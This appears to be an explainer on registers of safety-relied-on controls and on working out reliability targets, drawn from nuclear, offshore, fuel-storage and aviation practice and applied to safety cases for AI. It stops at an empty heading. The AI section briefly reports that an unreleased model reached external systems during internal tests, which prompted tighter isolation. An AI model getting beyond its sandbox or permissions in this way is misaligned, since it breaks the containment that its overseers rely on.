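# Registers of safety-relied-on controls and reliability requirements for AI systems

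## What is a register of safety-relied-on controls?

A register of safety-relied-on controls is a maintained list of the equipment, software and human tasks that a safety claim depends on. Each entry names one control and records what it must do, how often it may fail, what evidence supports that figure and who looks after it. The law already requires such lists, under other names, for some nuclear plants and for offshore oil and gas installations. AI developers have begun to write safety arguments too, and these depend on controls such as content filters and human reviewers.

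The list supports a larger work, the safety case. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins et al., 2025) uses a British defence standard's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one application in one operating environment. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and the offshore oil and rail industries followed after disasters of their own. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and assumes the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. The objectives concern unacceptable harms, which the case must show are prevented or sufficiently unlikely.

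"Control" here means any measure that prevents an unacceptable outcome or limits its effects, such as a valve, a program, a trained model or a person with a checklist. Plant engineers also use the word for the everyday regulation of a process, and some AI researchers use it for the narrower problem of containing a model that might work against its developers. *Safety-related*, an entry in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary, is a precedent for the broad sense because it covers procedures as well as hardware. A control is safety-relied-on if the safety argument fails without it.

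### A tank that can overfill

For example, suppose a pipeline fills a storage tank with petrol. The unacceptable outcome is that the tank overflows and the petrol vapour forms a cloud and explodes. A gauge measures the level and displays it in a control room. If the level climbs too high, an alarm sounds and an operator should close the inlet valve. If the level keeps rising, a separate switch higher up the tank shuts an automatic valve without anyone's help.

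Under British guidance, the alarm, the operator and the automatic valve count as two safeguards at most. PSLG's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, issued in 2009 by a group drawn from industry and regulators, accepts a protection only if it is effective, independent and auditable. To be effective, it must detect the danger, determine what to do about it and act in time. An alarm only detects, so it counts only as part of one control that also includes the operator who hears it, any communication link the operator needs and the valve the operator closes. The separate switch, its logic and its automatic valve make up another control. If both controls close the same physical valve, they are not independent, and the simplest form of the analysis counts them as one.

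How the trouble starts determines which of the two the safety argument depends on. An accident sequence is an initiating event followed by the control failures that must occur before the harm. Suppose the gauge sticks while the tank is filling. The alarm takes its reading from the same gauge, so it will stay silent, and only the switch and its valve can prevent the overflow. If someone instead routes a delivery to the wrong tank, the gauge works and the alarm sounds. The argument may then count on the operator's response, provided that the person watching the filling is sufficiently independent of the person who made the routing mistake and that enough time is left to stop the flow.

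The tank has other useful features that the argument does not rely on. Operators can set reminders, known as stop gauges, that go off when a filling operation nears its planned end. PSLG gives these no credit as a separate protection, because nobody designs or manages them to the safety standard and because they depend on the same operator who has to stop the transfer. PSLG also warns that operators may come to depend on the reminder to know when to act, and an analyst who misses this will give the operator too much credit. The wall around the tank, called a bund, cannot stop a vapour cloud, so it does not support an argument about explosions, but an argument about groundwater pollution may well rely on it.

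Something close to the stuck-gauge sequence happened at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London on 11 December 2005. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the account by the British regulators of major accident hazards, gives the times. At 03:05 the gauge on Tank 912 stopped registering the rising petrol, so its three alarms could not sound, and the control-room staff usually relied on alarms. The independent switch also failed. Its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position, but the maintenance contractor's staff had left the padlock off, apparently thinking it was an anti-tamper device. Petrol was spilling from the roof vents by 05:37, and the vapour cloud exploded just after 06:01, injuring more than 40 people.

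The gauge could also compare the intended movement of fuel with the actual movement and raise an alarm if they differed. A paper hosted by JRC, the European Commission's research centre, reports that this function appears not to have been set up correctly for that tank, and that operators had not been using it properly. The function might have helped that night, but nobody could have relied on it in a safety argument. The padlock, by contrast, was part of a safety-relied-on control, though apparently nobody at the contractor knew this.

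### Controls that wait and controls that run

The automatic valve may sit idle for years. A demand is an occasion on which it must act. The Norwegian university NTNU and the research institute SINTEF note that IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for safety instruments, never formally defines the word, and they interpret it as a predefined state or event that requires a response. For a control that acts rarely, the natural measure is the probability of failure on demand (PFD). If a demand occurs once every ten years and the valve has a PFD of 0.01, petrol will get past it about once in a thousand years.

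PFDs for people are usually much higher. When the alarm runs through the ordinary filling system, PSLG lets the analyst credit the alarm and operator together with at most a tenfold reduction in risk. That is a PFD of 0.1, so the analyst must assume that they fail to prevent at least one overfill in ten.

Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* why idle controls need their own measure. A dangerous failure in such a control may stay hidden for some time, and it does no harm until the control is needed. The relevant measure is therefore the probability that the control is already broken at that moment.

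Other controls must work continuously. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?*, a manufacturer's page with extracts from the standards, gives a furnace's burner control and an aircraft's fly-by-wire system as examples. It lists anti-lock brakes and chemical-plant protection systems as controls that act on demand. When a continuous control fails, the failure itself can start an accident unless something else intervenes. The reliability of a continuous control is measured by how often it fails dangerously, per hour or per year.

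The tank's ordinary level control is of this continuous kind. PSLG does not let an analyst claim fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour for it, unless the site operator designs and runs the whole system to the safety standard. That limit is about 0.09 failures a year, or one in roughly eleven years. PSLG applies this limit even when the control has a good operating record, because small changes to ordinary control hardware and software may escape the strict review that safety equipment receives.

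The two measures have different units, and confusing them is dangerous. A PFD of 10⁻⁵ would be an extraordinary achievement, while 10⁻⁵ failures per hour is the best the guidance expects from ordinary plant equipment. The boundary between the modes is not sharp either. The standards set it at one demand a year, but NTNU and SINTEF report that IEC 61511 permits either measure for controls that act more often than that without running continuously. A filter that screens requests to a chatbot would face demands far more often than once a year. If it met 100 harmful requests a day and had a PFD of 0.01, it would let through about one a day, so a PFD that seems respectable for a tank valve could be far too high for this filter.

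### What an entry contains

The fields below would suit most registers. The right-hand column fills them in for the tank's automatic shut-off, with invented figures.

| Field | What it is for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Fixes what the control must detect and do | Detect petrol at the top safe level and close the inlet valve |
| Accident sequences served | Ties the control to the safety argument | Stuck gauge; missed stop; misrouted delivery |
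| Reliability target | Sets the highest PFD or failure frequency the argument can bear | PFD no higher than 0.01 |
| Performance standard | Gives tests a measurable pass mark | Valve fully shut within 60 seconds of detection |
| Evidence | Supports the claim that the control meets its target | Test records and failure history from this site |
| Dependencies | Exposes shared parts and hidden conditions | Power supply; padlock on the test lever |
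| Owner | Makes one person answerable | Site instrument engineer |
| Test interval | Limits how long a hidden fault can last | Full test every six months |
| Action when out of service | Keeps the argument true during a failure or repair | No deliveries into the tank |

HSE's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, a 2007 report from the British safety regulator and the fuel industry with the same title as PSLG's, calls for sites to decide the required level of integrity before they install the equipment. A site that buys first will be tempted to set that target at whatever the equipment achieves. The target also depends on a complete list of accident sequences, and such lists have had gaps. According to PSLG, HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* found incomplete lists of initiating events in its sample of tank studies, so the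 studies may have underestimated how often the protections would have to act.

A control can be reliable and still too slow, so the performance standard needs its own line in the register. Petrol was entering Tank 912 at about 550 cubic metres an hour while the gauge was stuck. At that rate, each minute of delay adds about 9,000 litres. If a valve always closed but took ten minutes to do so, the tank would need a lot of empty space above the level that triggers the valve.

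PSLG prefers data from the operation under review or a similar one, because manufacturers may have obtained their figures in idealised conditions and performance on a real site can be considerably worse. HSE asks operators to keep the results of every test, including the faults they found and the repairs they made. It wants the tests to run end to end, from the detector at the liquid surface to the valve, at intervals calculated from the failure history and the required PFD. At Buncefield, workers left the switch's lever unsecured after the periodic tests, which created the kind of hidden fault the tests were meant to reveal.

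The remaining fields cover what people know about a control and who makes decisions about it. At Buncefield, the switch manufacturer failed to pass on the importance of the padlock, and neither the contractor nor the site operator learned of it. An entry that listed the padlock under dependencies and named one owner would have provided a place to record this. The gauge had stuck intermittently since its service in August, and staff and contractors responded with temporary fixes while deliveries continued. A stated action for a faulty gauge would have given the shift supervisor a rule to apply, though it is less certain that anyone would have applied it. The COMAH Competent Authority found that the site's tank-filling procedures were deficient and poorly followed, even though independent auditors had looked at them.

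A register can also include people's actions. eCFR's *§ 70.4 Definitions*, part of the US rules for plants that process nuclear fuel, uses the corresponding term "items relied on for safety", which covers the activities of personnel as well as equipment. A plant may list more items than the minimum it needs to comply. The same rules use "management measures" for the continuing work that keeps items available and reliable, such as maintenance, training, audits and control of design changes. For an operator's response to an alarm, PSLG suggests practical exercises, checks of training records and some equivalent of the functional test used for a valve.

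### Risk registers, hazard logs and model inventories

Many organisations already keep similar-looking documents, such as risk registers, which list things that might go wrong and usually rate their likelihood and severity. For the tank, one row might read "petrol overflow and explosion", with a rating that somebody lowered because protective equipment exists. The row may not show whether the lower rating depends on the switch, the alarm or both.

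A hazard log tracks each dangerous condition through the life of a project and records the measures taken against it. It comes closer to a register of controls, because an engineer can use it to trace hazards to controls. But it is organized by hazard, so the same switch might appear under six hazards with six different descriptions, and no single entry would list its required reliability or its next test.

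A model inventory is a list of assets that can show which AI models a company runs, in which versions and for what purpose. It would not include permission checks or human reviewers, because they are not models, and many of the models it does include may have no safety role.

Under the US nuclear-fuel rules, a plant uses one analysis to identify first its hazards, then the accident sequences with their likelihood and consequences, and then the items relied on for safety. A register lists the items relied on for safety and refers back to the hazards and accident sequences.

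### Why the question arises for AI

Habli and colleagues describe AI systems as typically combining models with ordinary software, hardware and human operators. Some of these systems' controls are learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from a written specification. Safety arguments for these systems now cite filters, permissions, isolation from outside networks and human review, often without stating how reliable each must be. In August 2026, OpenAI was tightening the isolation, network access and permissions of its research systems after an unreleased model had reached external systems during internal tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Safety cases for the most capable models are also recent, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls the debate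 about them nascent. A sketch of one by Buhl and colleagues defines unacceptable risk as a probability of 10⁻⁷ or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. It includes an AI assistant that flags suspected misuse to a member of staff, but doesn't specify how many cases the assistant may miss or how quickly the person must respond. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration, and its main argument is that the model lacks the ability to cause such harm, so it is unclear whether the argument depends on the monitoring or treats it only as an aid.

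## How do hazardous industries decide which controls go on the list?

The sketch by Buhl and colleagues does not make clear whether its argument depends on the misuse monitor. An American nuclear fuel plant would have to determine which controls it relies on, because federal law sets a test for this that the plant must apply to every serious accident its analysts consider credible.

### The American rule for nuclear fuel plants

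The test appears in Subpart H of 10 CFR Part 70, a set of rules for plants that hold enough fissile material to sustain a chain reaction, such as those that turn enriched uranium into reactor fuel. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted the rules in 2000, after a near-accident at a fuel plant in 1991 prompted a review. eCFR's *Performance requirements*, the text of section 70.61, defines two grades of event by the harm they could cause and sets a required likelihood for each.

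| | High-consequence event | Intermediate-consequence event |
|---|---|---|
| Required likelihood with controls in place | Highly unlikely | Unlikely |
| Acute radiation dose to a worker | 1 Sv or more | 0.25 Sv or more |
| Acute dose to someone outside the controlled area | 0.25 Sv or more | 0.05 Sv or more |
| Radioactive release | Someone outside takes in 30 mg or more of soluble uranium | A day's average release exceeds 5,000 times the listed concentration |
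| Chemical exposure of a worker | Could endanger life | Could cause irreversible or other serious, lasting harm |
| Chemical exposure of someone outside | Could cause irreversible or other serious, lasting harm | Could cause mild, temporary harm |

The sievert (Sv) is a unit of radiation dose to the body, and 1 Sv received all at once can cause radiation sickness. A plant may meet the requirement by making the event rare enough, for example with a valve that stops a leak, or by keeping its effects below the threshold, for example with a filter that traps most of the leaked material.

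The rule gives plants less freedom over criticality, an accidental chain reaction that releases a burst of radiation. Every process must stay short of a chain reaction, by an approved margin, in normal conditions and in any credible abnormal ones. Plants must also rely mainly on prevention rather than on thick shielding.

The choice of thresholds affects the length of the list. During the rulemaking, a commenter asked for dose limits on the smaller events expected in ordinary operation. NRC (2000) records the concern that such limits could increase the amount of equipment relied on for safety and affect the design of a planned plutonium fuel plant. The NRC kept the rule unchanged and pointed to its existing dose limits for normal operation.

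Once the harms are defined, the plant looks for ways they could happen by doing an integrated safety analysis, a study of every process on the site. According to NRC's *Integrated Safety Analysis*, the study must cover process faults, spills, fires and explosions inside the plant. It normally also covers at least floods, high winds, tornadoes, earthquakes, outside fires, transport accidents and accidents at neighbouring factories. Section 70.62, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires the plant to record what each control it relies on does, and the assumptions and conditions under which it relies on that control. The padlock on the Buncefield switch is an example of such a condition.

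Suppose a plant keeps uranium solution in narrow tanks, whose shape prevents a chain reaction, and drains its waste into a wide tank, where one could occur. The accident sequence begins when concentrated solution enters the waste line. An instrument on the line measures the uranium and shuts a valve if the concentration is too high. Separately, a technician takes a sample before each transfer and waits for the laboratory's result. If the plant needs both controls to make the accident rare enough, both go on the list, even though the second relies on a person following a procedure.

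Section 70.61(e) requires the plant to designate each "engineered or administrative control" necessary to meet the performance requirements as an item relied on for safety and to apply management measures to it. A procedure is an administrative control, so the requirement covers it too.

The word "necessary" leaves the plant some choice. If it has three controls and any two would be enough, it can choose which two to credit and treat the third as extra protection. Listing a control brings maintenance, reporting and inspection duties, so a plant has a reason to credit as few as it can justify. The plant also helps set the standard. Under section 70.65, which FindLaw reproduces, each applicant gives its own definitions of "unlikely", "highly unlikely" and "credible", and the NRC has accepted different definitions at different plants. Two plants with identical waste tanks could therefore list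 different controls.

### The sole-item list

The plant sends the NRC a summary of its analysis, and section 70.65 requires the summary to contain two lists. The first, under paragraph (b)(6), includes all items relied on for safety, with enough detail to show what each one does. The second, under paragraph (b)(8), includes every item that is the only protection in an accident sequence that would otherwise exceed the limits.

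An item can be one of several safeguards in one accident sequence and the only one in another. Suppose a worker at the imaginary plant drains a tank through a temporary hose that bypasses the measuring instrument. Only the sample check can then prevent the accident, so the sampling procedure belongs on the sole-item list. Similarly, once the gauge had stuck at Buncefield, only the overfill switch could prevent the accident.

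This list shows a reviewer where a single failure would be enough to cause harm. Section 70.72 lets a plant make many changes without asking the NRC first, but not changes that alter a sole item on the list.

NRC reviewers approve the summary and examine part of the full analysis, which stays at the plant. A reviewer therefore sees every item on the list, but may see only some of the plant's reasons for leaving other controls off. The summary goes on the public docket but does not become part of the licence.

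### Safety-critical elements offshore

Britain's offshore oil and gas industry uses a broader test for equipment, which grew out of a disaster on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea. On 6 July 1988, the night shift started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed a safety valve from its pipework. Flammable liquid escaped through a loosely fitted cover and exploded. The platform's diesel fire pumps could not start automatically because staff had switched them to manual to protect divers working near the water intakes. Heat from the fire later burst gas pipelines connecting Piper Alpha to other platforms, and 167 people died.

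In 1990, Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that operators submit a safety case for each installation. Regulations made this compulsory in 1992. In 1996 the government added a duty to identify the installation's "safety-critical elements" and have an independent person verify them.

The current definition is in *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. A part of an installation is critical if its failure could cause or contribute substantially to a major accident, or if one of its purposes is to prevent a major accident or limit the effects. The definition includes computer programs, so the software that controls when a well is shut counts along with the valve that shuts it.

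The offshore test's failure ground covers equipment that isn't a safeguard, such as a pipe carrying gas up from the seabed, because its rupture could feed a fire, as it did on Piper Alpha. Under the American fuel-plant rule, the rupture would be an initiating event, and the pipe would go on the list only if the safety case relied on its strength. Under the offshore purpose ground, a fire pump qualifies because of what it is for, even if no calculation shows that the safety case needs it. If the offshore test were applied to the petrol tank, it would probably cover the ordinary level gauge and perhaps the stop-gauge reminders that PSLG refuses to credit.

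But the offshore definition covers only the installation and its plant. It would exclude the sampling procedure at the imaginary fuel plant because a person carries it out. Offshore operators cover such tasks in their management system, which the safety case must also describe. The difference matters because the first failure on Piper Alpha was in the handover between shifts. A list of critical equipment could have included the missing valve and the fire pumps, but the handover would have had to be covered elsewhere.

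The 2015 regulations also extended the test to environmental harm, following a European directive prompted by the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010. The elements became "safety and environmental-critical elements", and the definition of a major accident now includes a major environmental incident. A device that limits the oil reaching the sea after a blowout can now qualify even if it does nothing to protect the crew. However, the environmental incident must result from one of the other listed events, such as a fire, a loss of well control or serious structural damage. Most of these count only if they cause death or serious injury or have a significant potential to do so. For fires, structural damage and pollution, the regulations treat a normally unattended installation as if people were aboard, so operators can't avoid the test by leaving a platform empty.

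Some fire and gas detectors, firefighting equipment and rescue equipment may fall outside the definition of a critical element. The regulations put many of these in a separate class called "specified plant". Amendments in force since April 2026 extend the regime to offshore carbon storage and hydrogen production.

### Shortening the list for reactors

A broad test catches more of the controls that matter, but it can also add many that matter very little. American power reactors had this problem by the 1990s. Their rules define equipment as safety-related if the plant needs it to withstand a fixed set of postulated accidents, and such equipment must meet strict requirements for quality assurance, testing and records. Engineers had chosen most of those accidents by judgement. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) later let them calculate how often combinations of failures would damage the reactor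 core. They found that some safety-related parts barely affected the risk, while some parts not classed as safety-related affected it a good deal.

The NRC responded in 2004 with 10 CFR 50.69, a voluntary rule that lets an operator sort equipment by safety significance as well as by its existing classification. This produces four risk-informed safety classes (RISCs).

| | High safety significance | Low safety significance |
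|---|---|---|
| Safety-related | RISC-1: keeps the full special requirements | RISC-3: must still work, but under lighter requirements |
| Not safety-related | RISC-2: gains requirements that match the credit the risk assessment gives it | RISC-4: has no special requirements |

NEI 00-04, the Nuclear Energy Institute's industry guideline for the rule, uses two measures of a component's importance. Fussell–Vesely importance is the fraction of the calculated core damage frequency that comes from accident sequences in which the component fails. Risk achievement worth is the factor by which that frequency would rise if the component never worked. A component becomes a candidate for high significance if its Fussell–Vesely importance exceeds 0.005 or its risk achievement worth exceeds 2.

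The guideline uses both measures because they can disagree. Suppose that *F* is 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year and that a pump fails once in a thousand demands. Sequences involving its failure contribute 4 × 10⁻⁸ a year, so its Fussell–Vesely importance is 0.002, and it looks unimportant. If the pump never worked, those sequences would become a thousand times more frequent and *F* would rise to about 6 × 10⁻⁵ a year. Its risk achievement worth is therefore about 3, which exceeds the threshold. The pump contributes little to the risk because it is reliable, and an operator who relaxed its maintenance because of the low Fussell–Vesely figure might make it less reliable.

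A panel of plant experts then reviews the results and considers matters that the model handles badly, such as whether several layers of protection would remain. The operator must also show that overall risk would rise only slightly if the low-significance equipment became less reliable under its lighter treatment. These steps help, but the ranking still depends on the risk assessment. If the assessment misses an accident sequence, the ranking will not count the role of components that would have stopped it, and the panel has to find the gap some other way.

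The South Texas Project, a two-reactor station, tried the approach under an exemption granted in 2001, and the Vogtle plant in Georgia received the first approval under the rule itself in 2014. In March 2026 the NRC's commissioners affirmed Part 53, a voluntary licensing route for new reactor designs. Campbell (2026) explains in *Navigating Nuclear* that this route makes PRA central to safety classification, whereas the older routes used it largely to complement other methods.

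### The 2026 proposal to leave some structures off

The NRC now wants to shorten the fuel-plant list as well. Under the current rule, if a plant's analysis relies on a building to stay standing in an earthquake, the building normally becomes an item relied on for safety. NRC's *Modernizing Materials Licensing* would offer an alternative for structures that the analysis relies on only to remain stable in natural disasters. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Licensing Rewrite for Advanced Nuclear Fuel Infrastructure*, the NRC released the proposal on 18 June 2026 and described the whole package as deregulatory.

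The alternative would not apply to a wall that must also contain a radioactive release, or to a structure that the analysis credits in an accident with some other cause. The plant would still have to identify the structure in its application, show that the structure meets the performance requirements, submit the technical basis for using the alternative, and keep the structure sound through management measures.

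The NRC mainly wants to reduce the burden on plants. A licensee that wants to leave such a structure off the list must currently request an exemption, and the NRC had already described an acceptable way to do so in a letter of February 2025. The agency also expects that established engineering standards may often be enough to show that a building limits the risk. This argument is reasonable for buildings because evidence about them comes mostly from design calculations and inspections. A plant can test a valve every six months and count its failures, but it cannot test a wall by subjecting it to an earthquake.

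Such a building would remain a safety-relied-on control in the sense used here, because the safety argument would still fail without it. The proposal would in effect put it on a second list with lighter duties. Event reports would be less demanding, and the extra rules for sole items would not apply even if nothing else protected against the earthquake. The plant could also alter the building without prior approval as long as it preserved the structure's stability, so more would depend on the plant's own judgement, for instance when someone wants to cut a new opening through a wall. Little may be lost if the application's list is accurate and the engineers consult it, but the lighter label could have an effect that the NRC does not intend if they come to think of the building as "not safety equipment".

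The NRC had not issued a final rule by October 2026. In June, American Nuclear Society's *NRC to make sweeping changes to fuel cycle regs* (2026) reported that the notice would soon appear in the Federal Register and that the NRC would then take comments. The proposal allows 45 days for comments. In October, ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*, an article about a separate rule for reactors, still called the fuel-cycle changes a proposal. According to Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Trump EO Tracker)*, a presidential order of May 2025 gave the NRC 18 months, until late November 2026, to finish its revised rules.

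### A wrong entry on the Boeing 737 MAX

In a functional hazard assessment, aircraft makers classify the possible failures of each function by severity, using classes such as minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. The class determines how rare the failure must be and how closely the maker must analyse its causes. A "major" failure adds significantly to the crew's workload but leaves them able to cope. A "catastrophic" failure would probably destroy the aircraft, so American certification guidance does not allow any single fault to cause one.

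Boeing's 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, carried flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The aircraft's engines were larger and sat further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how it handled at steep nose-up angles. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight.

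Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". It assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the stabiliser movement and counter it with switches they already knew how to use. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the stabiliser in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but it did not change the classification.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. A faulty sensor reading had made the plane's MCAS software push the nose down repeatedly. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019 after the same software acted on another false reading, and 157 people died.

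In a September 2019 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the weakness in Boeing's assessment to its simulator tests of how pilots would respond, which had reproduced the unwanted stabiliser movement but not the sensor fault that could cause it. On the accident flights, the false reading also made the control column shake and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. The pilots had to make sense of all this while the nose kept dropping. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee concluded in its final report on the Lion Air crash that a single sensor had seemed acceptable because of incorrect assumptions about the pilots' response and an incomplete review of these combined effects.

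Other inquiries found faults in the information Boeing gave regulators. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from ten aviation authorities and NASA, found that Boeing had not evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function in its certification documents. In 2020 the US House transportation committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator, and had described the result as catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing had not told the regulator about this result.

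Boeing's classification relied on the pilots as a control, but its flight manuals did not tell them that MCAS existed. Under a rule like the one for fuel plants, the analyst would have had to list the pilots' response as an administrative item, with its assumptions, and probably as the sole protection in that sequence. A reviewer could then have tested the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds.

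Investigators disagreed over whether the pilots could have prevented the second accident. Ethiopia's final report, published in 2022, attributed the crash to MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was part of the cause but argued that the crew could have recovered by following the existing procedures. The US Federal Aviation Administration let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, with software that compares both sensors, stays inactive if they disagree and normally acts only once per event. It also required pilots to train in a simulator for an MCAS failure.

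## How is a reliability target worked out for each control?

Requiring an accident to be "highly unlikely" limits how often it may happen. To work out from that limit how reliable one valve or one checklist has to be, the analyst must estimate how often trouble starts and identify which controls would then have to fail before the harm occurs.

### Multiplying forwards and dividing backwards

Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, describes an imaginary fuel terminal where a tank receives 50 deliveries of petrol a year and staff open the valves to the wrong tank once in every 200 deliveries. He expects real sites to justify their own figures. The mistake happens 50 × 1/200 = 0.25 times a year, or once every four years. If the alarm and the operator together have a PFD of 0.1, they miss one mistake in ten, so the automatic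 shut-off has to act 0.025 times a year. If the shut-off has a PFD of 0.01, the tank overflows 0.00025 times a year, or once in 4,000 years.

The general relation for one accident sequence is

*F* = *f* × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × … × PFDₙ

where *F* is the frequency of the accident, *f* is the frequency of the initiating event, and each PFD belongs to a control that must fail afterwards. The PFDs are pure numbers, so if *f* is per year then *F* is too.

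The relation holds only if the controls fail independently. Strictly, PFD₂ should be the chance that the second control fails when the first has already failed. If a power cut disables both, that chance is close to 1 during the cut, and the second control adds almost no protection.

To set targets, the analyst runs the calculation backwards. Suppose the tolerable rate is one overflow in 10,000 years, or 0.0001 a year. Dividing by the 0.25 mistakes a year gives 0.0004, the combined PFD the two controls must reach. Both could have a PFD of 0.02, or one could have 0.1 and the other 0.004. The choice depends on what each control can credibly achieve. British guidance allows a PFD no better than 0.1 for the alarm and operator, so the shut-off must reach 0.004. The site could also add a third control, or have a second person check the valves before each delivery. If that check halved the mistakes,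 the shut-off's target would relax to 0.008.

The tolerable frequency is a decision about risk and can't be calculated from the equation. Chambers writes that good practice in Britain is to set it as low as is reasonably practicable, as expected under safety law. It also has to match the outcome being studied. Not every overflow ignites, and people are not always nearby, so a site that sets a limit on how often deaths occur may tolerate overflows more often than that, if it can defend its estimates of the chances of ignition and of people being nearby.

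### Layers of protection analysis

Chemical companies do this calculation using a standard method called layers of protection analysis (LOPA). The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body in the United States, developed it in the 1990s with companies including Dow. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), discussions at a 1997 conference led to the 2001 book that set out the method.

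The analyst starts with one hazardous scenario, such as an overfilled tank, and estimates how often each initiating event occurs. The analyst then credits each layer of protection that is effective and independent, and compares the resulting frequency with the target. If the frequency is too high, the site must add a layer or improve one. AIChE's *LOPA* describes this as a simplified method that uses order-of-magnitude estimates and treats one cause and its consequence at a time.

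Treating causes one at a time can produce a target that is too lenient. The imaginary tank could also overflow because its gauge sticks. Suppose the gauge sticks 0.088 times a year, the lowest failure rate that British guidance allows an analyst to claim for an ordinary level control. The alarm takes its reading from the same gauge, so the analyst can't count it as protection against this cause.

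| Initiating event | Times a year | PFD of alarm and operator | Demands on the shut-off per year | PFD the shut-off needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tank | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.004 |
| Stuck gauge | 0.088 | 1 (no credit) | 0.088 | 0.0011 |
| Both together | | | 0.113 | 0.0009 |

If an analyst worked out a target for each event separately and kept the stricter one, the target would be 0.0011. Even if the shut-off met that target, overflows would exceed the frequency the site tolerates by more than a quarter, because both events place demands on the same equipment. Chambers recommends adding up all the credible initiating events on one worksheet, and he typically sees three to five in a study. If five events placed equal demands on the shut-off, working them out separately would give a target five times too lenient.

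### Adding scores instead of multiplying

American fuel plants often use a version of the calculation that replaces multiplication with addition. It appears in NUREG-1520, the guide NRC staff follow when reviewing a plant's safety analysis. The analyst gives each event a score, roughly the base-10 logarithm of its frequency or probability. An event that happens once in ten years scores −1, and a control with a PFD of 0.001 scores −3. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original numbers, so the total is the score of the whole accident sequence.

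NRC's *Use of Appendix A Risk Index Methodology*, an annex the agency wrote after plants applied the method inconsistently, sets the thresholds. A sequence counts as "highly unlikely" if its total is −5 or lower, meaning about once in 100,000 years or less often, and as "unlikely" if its total is −4 or lower. A plant may propose other definitions, but one that wants credit for using this method has to follow all of the guidance or justify the difference.

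The guide applies the method to a machine that blends uranium oxide powder. A chain reaction on the floor beneath it would require a large leak of powder and enough water, which makes a reaction easier to start. Such a leak is expected once in ten years, which scores −1. Staff would take about an hour to clear the powder, roughly 10⁻⁴ of a year, so the duration scores −4. Water reaches the floor about once in a hundred years, which scores −2. The total is −7, well within the "highly unlikely" range.

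The total depends on the order of events. If the water comes first, the floor stays wet for about eight hours, which scores −3, and the total becomes −2 − 3 − 1 = −6. This sequence is ten times more likely than the other, even though the leak and the water are the same, so the analyst has to score both. The total also depends on how quickly people clean up. If leaked powder could lie unnoticed for a month, its duration would score −1 and the total would be −4, which fails the test for a chain reaction.

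The blender's seals and the dry floor are continuous controls, meaning they must hold all the time, and each fails at some rate per year. Multiplying the two rates gives a number "per year per year", which is not an accident frequency. The calculation therefore also multiplies by how long the first failure lasts. This corrects the units and reflects that the second failure must happen before anyone repairs the first. An on-demand control needs no duration because the initiating event triggers it. The annex distinguishes four cases.

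| Initiating event | Later failure | Accident frequency | Example from the annex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a yearly frequency | On-demand control | Frequency × PFD | Solution becomes too concentrated; a monitor fails to close a valve |
| Has a yearly frequency | Continuous control | Frequency × duration × frequency | Equipment loses its safe shape; sprinklers go off before staff restore it |
| Failure of an on-demand task | On-demand control | Demands per year × PFD × PFD | Operator fails to sample a batch; a monitor also fails |
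| Failure of an on-demand task | Continuous control | Demands per year × PFD × duration × frequency | Bad pump maintenance causes a spill; sprinklers go off before staff clean it up |

### Confusing a probability with a frequency

A score of −2 might mean "fails once in a hundred attempts" or "fails once in a hundred years", and you can't tell which from the number alone. The NRC annex shows the danger of confusing the two through the example of an operator who must sample uranium solution before sending it to a tank whose shape would allow a chain reaction. The operator gets this wrong once in a hundred times, so the PFD is 0.01 and the score is −2.

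| Transfers per year | Sampling failures per year | Correct score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | −2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | −1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 |

At 100 transfers a year, an analyst who enters −2 treats a yearly failure as one that happens once a century. The mistake also makes the target for the next control too lenient. Suppose an automatic monitor is the only remaining control to prevent the chain reaction. If the sampling is scored −2, the monitor seems to need only −3 to reach the required −5, which a good device might achieve. But the correct score for the sampling is 0, so the monitor needs −5, which is a PFD of 0.00001.

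Analysts sometimes make a similar mistake by assuming that the initiating event will happen and giving it a frequency score of 0. This looks cautious, but a score of 0 means once a year. If the event happens every week, the score should be 2, and using 0 understates the risk by a factor of about fifty.

The demand rate therefore belongs in the register with the PFD. The NRC expects plants to estimate demand rates conservatively, record the basis, and control any rate that could credibly change. If a plant goes from 10 transfers a year to 100, the accident becomes ten times more likely even though the equipment is the same.

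### Limits on the credit a control can earn

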